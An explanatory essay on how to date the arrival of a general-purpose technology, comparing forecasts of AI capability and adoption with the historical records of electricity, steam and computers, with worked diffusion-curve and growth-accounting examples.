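# When a technology wave has arrived, and whether AI is underhyped

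## What it means for a technology wave to arrive

A technology wave is the spread of a major invention, such as electricity or the computer, from its inventors to most of the economy. This takes decades, and economists, investors and engineers disagree about when a wave has arrived. Some date it from the invention, some from the year a set share of factories or households had the technology, and some only from the year it made workers measurably more productive. For artificial intelligence (AI), the disagreement is usually about whether the technology is underhyped or overhyped.

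Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 9 April 2025, "I honestly believe that the AI revolution is underhyped." According to the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he said companies were quickly building AI programmers that would replace human ones, and within a year would have AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students. He also said people thought of AI as ChatGPT, when it had become a system that reasons and plans. He made the same case in a TED talk that week, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, saying that most of the audience had formed their idea of AI two years earlier, from a chatbot that wrote well and made mistakes. These are mainly claims about capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions,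 whether or not anyone uses it for that.

People on the other side tend to look at use or at money. *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an August 2026 column in Business Standard, says that AI is "over-promising and has under-arrived". The columnist granted that AI could write basic software and had begun to solve mathematical problems that had defeated experts for years, but complained that few people used it for much. In the accounting firm PwC's latest global workforce survey, 14 per cent of workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) every day, and 6 per cent used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Wells Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, pointed instead to Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, in which a record net 38 per cent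 said that companies were putting too much money into AI.

These people could all be right. AI systems may be far more capable than most of Schmidt's listeners supposed, even if few workers use them daily and companies overpay for data centres.

### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions change one industry. Economists call the few that change nearly all industries general-purpose technologies, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought into use in a 1995 paper. (The usual abbreviation, GPT, is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT.) *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) takes three criteria from that work. The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes other new things easier to invent and produce, as electric motors did for household appliances.

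Jovanovic and Rousseau note that most technologies meet each criterion to some extent, so technologies differ in degree. Of their two cases, electricity spread more widely through American industry than computers had by the early 2000s, but computers improved faster, with prices falling at least a hundred times as fast as electricity's.

Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, find only two key features in the 1995 paper and trace a later definition that grew from four characteristics to six. They reject one of the six, that the technology has no substitutes, because gas and electricity companies fought hard over household customers in the 1930s and everyone counts electricity as a general-purpose technology. The definitions all include wide use and follow-on inventions. But a general-purpose technology often looks narrow and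 specialised at first, so an observer can confirm wide use only after it has happened. We can use the criteria to classify a technology, but they don't establish when it arrived.

### Five dates of arrival

Analysts use at least five different events to date an arrival, and the examples here come from several technologies.

| Arrival date | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Someone shows that the thing can be done | AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, finds a move new to human experts, 2016 (where Schmidt dates the start of the AI revolution) |
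| First usable product | Customers can use it outside the laboratory | A large central power station supplies part of New York from Pearl Street, 1882 |
| Adoption threshold | The share of people, firms or activity using it passes a set level | Electricity provides 1% of the horsepower in the median US manufacturing industry, about 1894 |
| Heavy use | Adopters do much of their work with it | Machines with their own electric motors spread through US factories, after 1915 |
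| Measurable effect on output | Output, usually per hour worked, rises visibly | Computers begin to show in US productivity figures, around 2005 in Jovanovic and Rousseau's judgement |

Even the adoption threshold, which looks like the most objective of these, depends on several choices. Jovanovic and Rousseau dated the start of each era to the year the technology's share reached one per cent in the median industry. This gave 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology, which was also the year of Intel's first microprocessor. They used one per cent as a common standard and did not insist that it was the right figure. But they measured electricity as a share of horsepower and computers as a share of the value of all equipment and buildings. For AI one could count people, firms, working hours or tasks, and each would give a different year.

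The gaps between the dates have several causes. Buyers who expect prices to keep falling have reason to wait. Some technologies need costly infrastructure first, as electricity needed wires, and others are worth little until many people have them. Early adopters also often fit a new technology into their old way of working. Textile mills, for example, at first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts that a steam engine had turned. That counts as adoption, but the large gains depend on reorganizing the work around the technology. Adoption is therefore different from intensity of use, which is how much of their work adopters do with the technology.

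The last date is late partly because the yearly gains are small. Suppose workers use a new tool for 5 per cent of all working hours and get 20 per cent more done in those hours. Output for the whole economy is then 1 per cent higher. If that gain builds up over ten years, it adds a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, which ordinary fluctuations will hide. Jovanovic and Rousseau also found that productivity growth in both the electricity and the computer eras was slower than in the decades just before. Cave and colleagues add that economists usually lack a base case, an estimate of how the same economy would have done without the technology. They also describe a trap in which new versions arrive so fast that the firms meant to build on them never benefit. Their example is mobile networks, but AI developers who replace their models every few months could create the same problem.

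### The S-shaped curve and its unknown ceiling

The spread of a technology through the economy over time, which economists call diffusion, often follows an S-shape: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last likely users join. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s(t) is the share of users at time t, and e is about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. The midpoint t₀ is when the share reaches half of K; growth speeds up until then and slows afterwards.

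The time a technology takes to go from 10 per cent to 90 per cent of its ceiling, K, depends only on the growth rate, r. It reaches 10 per cent when 1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)) = 10, which happens ln 9 / r before the midpoint, t₀, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same steps show that it reaches 90 per cent ln 9 / r after the midpoint. The whole rise therefore takes 2 × ln 9 / r, or about 4.4/r, which is ten years when r = 0.44 per year.

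K is much harder to estimate than r. Suppose two hypothetical technologies both have r = 0.5 per year and are both used by 0.5 per cent of firms in year 0. Adoption of technology A will level off at 20 per cent of firms (K = 20, t₀ = 7.3) and adoption of technology B at 80 per cent (K = 80, t₀ = 10.1).

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, % of firms | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 19.6 |
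| B, % of firms | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 38.6 | 73.5 |

For three years the two differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A survey with a one-point margin of error could not tell them apart until about year six, but by year fifteen one technology is in nearly four times as many firms as the other. The early curves are similar because K has little effect on growth while s is small compared with K, and growth is then almost exponential.

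*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in general. Early data give a good estimate of an S-curve's growth rate but a very poor one of its ceiling, and the reverse is true once the curve has passed its midpoint. The paper also constructs S-curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. If a technology followed such a curve, even infinitely many error-free observations from before the halfway point would not reveal the ceiling. Real diffusion may well be like this, since early adopters differ from the majority who follow. For instance, programmers' enthusiasm for AI is weak evidence of how nurses will respond to it.

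Forecasts from fitted curves have also done poorly in practice. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted an eventual total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues find that such forecasts typically place the curve's midpoint close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, so the estimated ceiling is often too low. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

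METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, rates AI systems by their 50 per cent time horizon, the length of software task that a system completes on its own half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a professional programmer needs to do it. METR's researchers had found that this horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. It fitted the points far more closely than METR's exponential did, but the comparison favours it, because Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised exactly the error they reported, while METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. They wrote that data alone could rule out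 neither continued exponential growth nor a plateau.

Later systems went well past the curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimates as 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, so if the horizon was still under 3 hours in June 2025, a midpoint in that month implies a ceiling below 6 hours. The Opus 4.6 estimate alone would not rule out such a ceiling, because the system had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and METR's range for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, however, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours. The June 2025 midpoint now looks like another one placed too close to the present, though it is not possible to tell from the later estimates where the real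 ceiling is, or whether there is one. Unlike adoption, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, a time horizon has no fixed maximum.

### What "underhyped" means

A technology is underhyped if a particular group's forecast, stated or implied, is lower than what happens on a particular measure by a particular date. It is overhyped if the forecast is higher. A claim of either kind can't be tested unless it specifies the group, the measure and the date.

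Whether AI is underhyped depends on whose expectations are meant, because expectations of AI differ so widely. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that researchers' opinions "diverge wildly", and contrast *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared such forecasts with figures that OpenAI had published about its own use of AI. From June to October, the length of real research task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. By that measure, *AI 2027* overhyped AI, but people who think of AI as a chatbot could still be underhyping it.

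Even "capability" is too loose a word for what is being measured. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the excitement over the 16-hour estimate, Gary Marcus objected that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time, and only on software tasks. Someone who needs a system to be right 99 times in 100 should expect much less of it. Schmidt switched measures within a single talk, from planning and reasoning to productivity. He cited an unnamed study that, on many assumptions, projected productivity growth of about 30 per cent a year, which would double output per hour in under three years. That forecast concerns output, and AI mathematicians, however good, would not be enough to make it true.

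A forecast can be wrong only in its timing. An enthusiast for technology B might predict the ceiling and growth rate correctly but expect the midpoint three years too early. In year 8, this person would expect nearly 50 per cent of firms to use it, when about 20 per cent do. By year 20, the forecast and actual adoption would be almost the same. The Business Standard columnist similarly conceded that AI's promoters might yet be right in the long run.

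Once all three are named, AI can be both underhyped on capability and overhyped on adoption. Suppose that late in 2025 a manager forecast that by the following summer the best AI systems would handle four-hour software tasks and a quarter of workers would be using agents. METR's central estimate for task length had reached 12 hours by February, three times the manager's forecast. The PwC figure for agent use that Business Standard cited in August was 6 per cent, about a quarter of the forecast. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May 2026 post in the newsletter Faster, Please, offers one explanation: a new test record does not by itself persuade a company to hand over the work. Stringham describes another from consulting, where executives bought chat licences for their staff as if access alone would change how the business ran.

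## Electricity in American factories

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that spread for decades before it made workers much more productive. American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity began to grow rapidly only in the 1920s. This well-documented case has become the main support for the idea that major technologies take decades to raise productivity.

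### From Pearl Street to the 1920s

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates its first use to drive factory machinery to about 1883. Most motors before 1885 had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison, made the first reliable larger ones. Edison's company encouraged its customers to use them, because its generators were needed for lighting in the evening and could run motors in the daytime at little extra cost. By 1889 electric motors in American manufacturing had a capacity of more than 15,000 horsepower, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the 5.8 million for all factory machinery. Printers and publishers had over a quarter of that electric capacity.

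Owners of large factories had little reason to switch to electricity. In 1891 Louis Bell told an audience at the Franklin Institute that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, since small steam engines wasted fuel, but that large plants should keep their engines unless they could get cheap power elsewhere. Long-distance transmission therefore mattered a great deal. The large hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls started up in 1895, and alternating current made it cheaper to send power a long way. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who date the start-up to 1894, say it was probably the defining moment in the change from steam to electricity.

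Electricity spread slowly in American factories at first. In 1899 electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of factory power, and electric light had reached 3 per cent of American homes, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of a paper by the Stanford economic historian Paul David. Steam engines still drove about 80 per cent of factory machinery. Electricity overtook steam within the next twenty years. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put its share of factory power at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. By 1929 nearly 70 per cent of homes had electricity, though only about 10 per cent of farms did.

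### Why the motor alone changed little

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) addressed economists who were puzzled that a wave of inventions in microelectronics and other fields had done so little for measured productivity. He argued that the same thing had happened with the dynamo, or electric generator. Manufacturers got the large gains only after changing how power moved around the factory, and then changing the factory itself.

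In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use. If a line shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

The earliest electric factories kept the shafts and replaced only the engine. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts, using power from a dam upriver. The mill's owners gained a convenient source of power, but the work upstairs went on as before. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites Devine's estimate that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of a manufacturer's costs, so the owners could not have saved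 much money by switching.

By the mid-1890s some engineers wanted to go further. H. C. Spaulding pointed out that the long shafts still lost a lot of power to friction and still had to turn whenever any machine was running. He proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. This arrangement, called group drive, remained popular until the 1920s. Many firms adopted it by adding motors to their existing equipment, so they were paying for two power systems at once. Their capital rose faster than their output, which held down measured productivity.

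Under the next arrangement, unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Firms had built multi-storey factories to keep the shafts short, with strong walls to hold up the overhead equipment. Now they could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of production. Workers no longer had to carry half-finished goods back to an earlier part of the building. This was a large saving, since Harry Jerome estimated in 1934 that moving materials took over 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill. Managers could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

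Few firms hurried to do this, mostly for good reasons. A steam-powered plant that still worked was not worth scrapping. Power from utilities became much cheaper in real terms only from about 1914 to 1917, as companies built large central stations and connected their networks. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, one site at a time. Damron finds that in North Carolina, 5 per cent of textile producers used electricity in 1905 and 83 per cent in 1926. Steam-powered factories switched more readily than water-powered ones, and corporations more readily than partnerships and sole owners, who probably found it harder to raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

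### The surge of the 1920s

David's evidence for a benefit from electricity is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. In American manufacturing it grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Over ten years, the lower rate adds 2 per cent to output from the same inputs, and the higher rate adds 68 per cent. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

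David then compared industries and found that those that had installed more secondary electric motors had a larger acceleration. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, about half of the five-point jump in the growth rate was associated with the growth of secondary motor capacity. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe secondary motors as stand-alone motors that ran machines, which would make them a good sign of unit drive. But Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, define them as motors that ran on electricity the plant generated itself. If so, a factory that bought all its power could have had a motor on every machine and no secondary motors. The result is also a correlation across industries, and an industry investing heavily for other reasons would have bought new motors too.

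Wages also rose sharply. More than a million Europeans a year had come to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of this immigration, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 then severely restricted it. After 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer, which suited the new factories, where one unreliable worker could hold up the line. They attribute the surge in productivity to the combination of electrification and higher wages. Productivity growth sped up in almost every industry, which suggests a general cause, but this pattern can't separate the effects of electricity and wages because both changed everywhere.

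Earlier researchers could not study individual factories because the census's original factory records for the period no longer exist. Damron followed individual North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926 and compared each mill with itself before and after it adopted electricity, which removes any fixed advantage the adopters already had. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. The extra machinery and energy they used explain little of the rise in output per worker, and they neither made better products nor ran more night shifts. This is consistent with gains from reorganization, but Damron's records list only each factory's power sources, not how it arranged its machines. Average wages rose in the electrified factories, most of all for the best-paid workers, while labour's share of output fell.

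### Dating the era from 1894 to 1930

Jovanovic and Rousseau start an era when a technology reaches 1 per cent adoption in the median industry and end it when the adoption curve flattens. For electricity, they used data from 15 manufacturing industries. Using the median prevents a few early adopters, such as printing, from determining the start date.

Their figures come at ten-year intervals, so they drew a straight line between 1890 and 1900 and found that it crossed 1 per cent in 1894. If the median industry had no electricity in 1890, its share would have risen by a quarter of a percentage point a year, to only about 2.5 per cent in 1900.

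The same method works for all factories together, whose share was 0.26 per cent in 1889 and at most 5 per cent in 1899. A straight line between those values crosses 1 per cent after 10 × (1 − 0.26) / (5 − 0.26) = 1.6 years, or in about 1891. Adoption was speeding up, so a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent is a better guide to the 10 per cent threshold than a straight line. On such a curve the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. The ratio rose nineteenfold in twenty years, from 5/95 in 1899 to about 50/50 in 1919, so the growth rate is ln 19 / 20 = 0.147 per year. At 10 per cent the ratio is 1/9, which the curve reaches ln 9 / 0.147 = 15 years before 1919, or in about 1904. The curve predicts 81 per cent for 1929, close to the actual figure of nearly 80.

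| Start of the era | Year | Years until the surge that began in 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Street power station opens | 1882 | 37 |
| 1% of power in the median industry | 1894 | 25 |
| 10% of all factory power | about 1904 | 15 |
| 50% of all factory power | about 1919 | 0 |

The start date shifts by 25 years between the lowest threshold and the highest. Manufacturers waited nearly four decades for their gains if we count from the opening of the Pearl Street power station, but not at all if we count from the year electricity supplied half their power. The gap between arrival and payoff therefore depends partly on which date counts as the arrival.

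The end date is also questionable. Adoption flattened in about 1929 in both factories and households, but households started connecting again a few years later. The Depression may have caused some of the plateau, in which case electrification was still incomplete when it paused in 1930.

### Other countries

If electric power raises productivity once it has spread widely, it should have done so outside the United States too. Ristuccia and Solomou collected figures on the electricity that manufacturers used per worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Americans were far ahead, using about three times as much per worker as Europeans for most of the period up to the late 1930s. Adoption followed similar paths in the other four countries, so productivity should have as well.

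Only the United States fitted the usual story, in which productivity growth surged in the 1920s as factories electrified. In Britain the trend in output per worker sped up and stayed faster through the 1920s and 1930s. Japan's also sped up between the wars, though the estimated date depends on the method. French manufacturers did well in the 1920s and then stagnated. In Germany growth was 2.1 per cent a year from 1886 to 1913 and 2.81 per cent from 1925 to 1938, but the difference was not statistically significant because growth varied so much between the wars. Even in the United States, Ristuccia and Solomou found the rise in the long-run trend mild beside the large swings of the 1920s and 1930s. David's contrast between two adjacent decades probably exaggerates the change, but a comparison that leaves out the First World War still shows a large jump. Output per hour grew 1.5 per cent a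 year between 1899 and 1914 and 5.1 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

Britain is hard to reconcile with David's account. In the early 1920s its manufacturers used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1907, more than a decade before the American productivity surge, yet British productivity was already picking up. One possible explanation is that latecomers can copy the finished system. David and Wright describe Japanese workshops that went straight to small electric motors without ever having had steam engines. Ristuccia and Solomou dispute their claim that British factories had electrified as fully as American ones by the late 1930s, but the two sides use different measures. David and Wright measured how far electricity had replaced other kinds of power, while electricity per worker is closer to a measure of how intensively factories used it. British factories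 could have caught up in adopting electricity but still used far less of it per worker, perhaps because it cost them about 50 per cent more.

Ristuccia and Solomou also examined 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Output per worker grew faster in industries whose electricity use per worker grew faster, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. This is weaker evidence against David than it looks, because five years in the middle of a depression is a short time for rebuilding a factory to show results, and a firm can use much more electricity without rearranging anything. Their comparison between countries is stronger evidence. It shows that electrification did not reliably produce a national surge in productivity, though it does not settle whether electrified factories did better than their neighbours, as Damron found they did. Ristuccia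 and Solomou suggest that economic policy and other shocks held back France and Germany.

### Steam

The steam engine is an earlier test of the same idea. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates how much steam power in factories, railways and steamships added to British labour productivity growth.

| Period | Steam's contribution to labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
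|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

The method is easiest to follow for factory engines between 1850 and 1870. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year, and income from steam engines was about 1.2 per cent of national income, so the extra engines added 5.2 × 0.012 = 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. Cheaper steam power also saved resources worth 1.2 per cent of national income over the twenty years, which added another 0.06 points a year. Factory engines therefore added 0.12 points in total, compared with 0.26 for railways and 0.03 for steamships.

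Between 1760 and 1800 horsepower per worker had grown almost as fast, at 4.3 per cent a year. But engines then earned only 0.1 per cent of national income, so even rapid growth in their number added almost nothing. James Watt's improved engine, patented in 1769, burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century, which finally made steam cheap enough to matter much. Even at its peak, steam added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, or about 8.5 per cent more output per worker after twenty years. Crafts does not count indirect benefits, such as firms gathering in larger towns, but he thinks these too came mostly after 1850.

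Steam's benefits also came late, about 80 years after Watt's engine, compared with about 40 years for electricity. But the delay was mainly because early engines were expensive to run, while electricity was delayed mainly because manufacturers had to rebuild their factories. Steam then made a modest contribution for decades, with no surge.

### Does every general-purpose technology pay off late?

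David's account of American factories holds up fairly well against these objections. Manufacturers could not get the main benefits of electricity without reorganizing, reorganizing took decades, and the factories that electrified gained by it. There is much less support for the general rule that every such technology brings a productivity surge after a delay. Electricity brought a clear surge on the expected pattern in only one of five countries, and steam brought a slow, modest gain. There are also too few cases to establish a rule. Economists disagree about which technologies to include, and Ristuccia and Solomou report that only steam, electricity and information technology appear on all eleven lists in a survey by the economic historian Alexander Field. People also compile such lists knowing which inventions became important, so they tend to leave out technologies that spread for a while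 and then disappointed.

David himself did not hold the strong version. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he wrote that the changes a new technology needs typically take decades, and that productivity gains are "neither assured" nor free of the cost of pursuing ideas that fail. He also thought that enthusiasts tend to see the distant future clearly but the immediate obstacles poorly, and that when their timing proves wrong, others wrongly dismiss the technology altogether.

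Adoption figures alone would not have settled such an argument. In 1830, steam supplied 47 per cent of the power that Britain drew from steam, water and wind, close to electricity's share of power in American factories in 1919. American manufacturers were starting their fastest decade of productivity growth that year, but steam's largest contribution in Britain did not come until about twenty years after 1830.

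## Computers and the internet

David wrote his 1990 paper on the dynamo because of a puzzle about computers. The economist Robert Solow had described it in 1987, writing, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line appeared in the New York Times Book Review on 12 July, according to Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote*. American firms had been buying computers for decades by then, yet output per hour was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Growth picked up around 1995 but fell back around 2004, so any account of computers has to explain why the faster growth came late and why it ended.

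### The record from 1971

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the computer era from 1971, the year Intel released its first microprocessor, but the match is largely a coincidence. Information technology (computers and software) must have reached their 1 per cent threshold through mainframes and other machines designed before the microprocessor. A mainframe had already predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. The date also depends on their choice to value each year's equipment at 1996 prices. Computer prices fell about 10,000-fold relative to consumer prices between 1960 and the late 1990s, so a 1971 computer counts for very little in their figures. At the prices firms paid at the time, information technology would probably have passed 1 per cent earlier.

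Computers spread less evenly than electric motors had. By 1975 information technology made up more than 5 per cent of the capital in the six leading sectors out of 62, while some of the others bought little until after 1985. According to The New York Review of Books, about one in four American workers used a computer when Solow made his remark, and about one in two did by the late 1990s.

Output per hour in the United States grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1 per cent a year after that, according to Triplett (1998) in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. Growth then rose to nearly 3 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, before falling to about 1.5 per cent in the 2010s, according to Syverson in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, finds that growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity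 Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the computer age the only burst of American productivity growth since the 1970s.

Nine years of growth at 3 per cent a year raise output per hour by 30 per cent, compared with 14 per cent at 1.5 per cent a year. By 2004, Americans were therefore producing about 14 per cent more per hour than they would have at the slower rate, and they kept that gain when growth later slowed.

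### Growth accounting

Economists looked for the computer's contribution with a method that Solow himself had pioneered in 1957. Growth accounting divides the growth of output among the things that produce it:

g(Y) = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s(L)g(L) + g(A)

Here g(Y) is the growth rate of output. Each type of capital (hardware, software, buildings and so on) has a growth rate g and a share s of all income in the economy, and labour has a growth rate g(L) and a share s(L). The remainder, g(A), is the growth of total factor productivity. Using income shares as weights assumes competition, under which firms buy each type of capital until it earns no more than it costs. If hardware earns 1.8 per cent of all income, then 1 per cent more hardware should raise output by 0.018 per cent.

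Nobody observes the income that computers earn, so economists estimate it from what a computer has to earn to be worth owning. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) does this for personal computers in 1997. Over the year, a computer lost about 30 per cent of its value to depreciation and another 34 per cent to falling prices. The normal return on capital, after costs, was about 4 per cent. A computer worth $1,000 therefore had to earn $680 that year. Economists multiply rates like this by the value of the hardware in use, then divide by total income, to get hardware's share of income.

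The rest is multiplication. These are Oliner and Sichel's figures for computer hardware in American business, leaving out farming:

| Period | Share of income, % | Growth of hardware stock, % a year | Share × growth, points a year | Published contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.0 | 31.4 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1991–95 | 1.4 | 17.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1996–99 | 1.8 | 36.0 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

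The last two columns differ slightly because Oliner and Sichel multiplied the figures for each year and then averaged the results. Software and communication equipment added about as much again. In total, information technology capital contributed 1.08 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–99, twice as much as in the early 1990s.

Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides turns this into an account of output per hour. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.61 per cent a year in 1991–95 to 2.66 per cent in 1996–99, a gain of 1.05 points. Oliner and Sichel attributed 0.46 points of the gain to the extra information technology that each worker had, and 0.26 to greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them, together about two-thirds of the speed-up. They inferred that efficiency from prices, since a chip maker whose prices fall sharply while its input costs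 hold steady must get more out of each input to stay in business. Greater efficiency outside computer and chip making added 0.32 points.

These effects are large by historical standards. Oliner and Sichel estimate that using information technology and making computers together added about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1996–99. Crafts, using a very similar method, estimates that steam added 0.41 points a year at its peak, though his figure is an average over twenty years rather than four.

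The method assumes that every type of capital earns the same return after costs, so it cannot show whether firms wasted money on computers, which matters for the paradox. Different assumptions can make the estimated contribution negative. Michael Kiley, a colleague of Oliner and Sichel at the Federal Reserve, assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work, and estimated that hardware had reduced growth by about 0.3 points a year since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel thought this overstated the disruption, because Kiley's model implies that training and support costs would drop sharply once the investment boom ended, whereas even old computer systems need constant upkeep. Other estimates of the contribution for 1996–98 ranged from 0.36 points (Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh) to 0.82 (Karl Whelan).

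The internet had added little to growth by 1999. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of that year's online sales, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10 per cent. The saving would be $15 billion, or 0.2 per cent of business output. Spread over four years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

### The productivity J-curve

Growth accounting counts only the inputs and outputs that statisticians record. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) notes that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology also has to train its staff, redesign its processes and find new ways to sell. This work creates lasting value, as putting up a building does, but the statistics count the building as output and usually record the work only as a cost.

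Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and each produces one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3 it takes ten of them off production to redesign the business around computers, so it gives up 20 units of output. The redesign is worth those 20 units, and from year 4 it earns a 15 per cent return, or 3 extra units a year.

| Year | Goods produced | Redesign work (unrecorded) | Recorded productivity | True total factor productivity |
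|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 onwards | 103 | 0 | 103 | 100 |

Recorded productivity drops by 10 per cent, then jumps by 14 per cent, and ends 3 per cent above where it began. On a graph this looks roughly like the letter J. True total factor productivity does not change. Output per worker is higher in year 4, but the firm lost production for two years to achieve this, and the increase is recorded in the statistics as a free improvement in efficiency.

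For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write the error in the growth rate as

true growth − recorded growth = (m − 1) × i × (g(I) − g(K))

where m is the value of all the assets a firm creates for each dollar of recorded investment, i is recorded investment as a share of output, g(I) is the growth rate of investment and g(K) is the growth rate of the capital stock. Say each dollar of computers comes with nine dollars of hidden assets, so that m = 10, and investment in computers is 1 per cent of output. If investment is growing by 15 per cent a year and the stock by 10 per cent, recorded growth is too low by 9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.45 points. If investment growth later drops to 4 per cent while the stock is still growing by 7 per cent, recorded growth is too high by 0.27 points. When the two rates are equal the error disappears, however large the hidden assets are. This is why the 2018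 paper found almost no error from research and development, on which firms have spent steadily for decades.

The most important number, m, comes from the stock market. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues found that investors valued firms at about $12 more for each dollar of computer capital the firms owned (standard error $4). If the market overvalued technology companies, as it did before the dot-com crash, the hidden assets would look bigger than they are. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), estimated total factor productivity is 15.9 per cent above the official level by the end of 2017.

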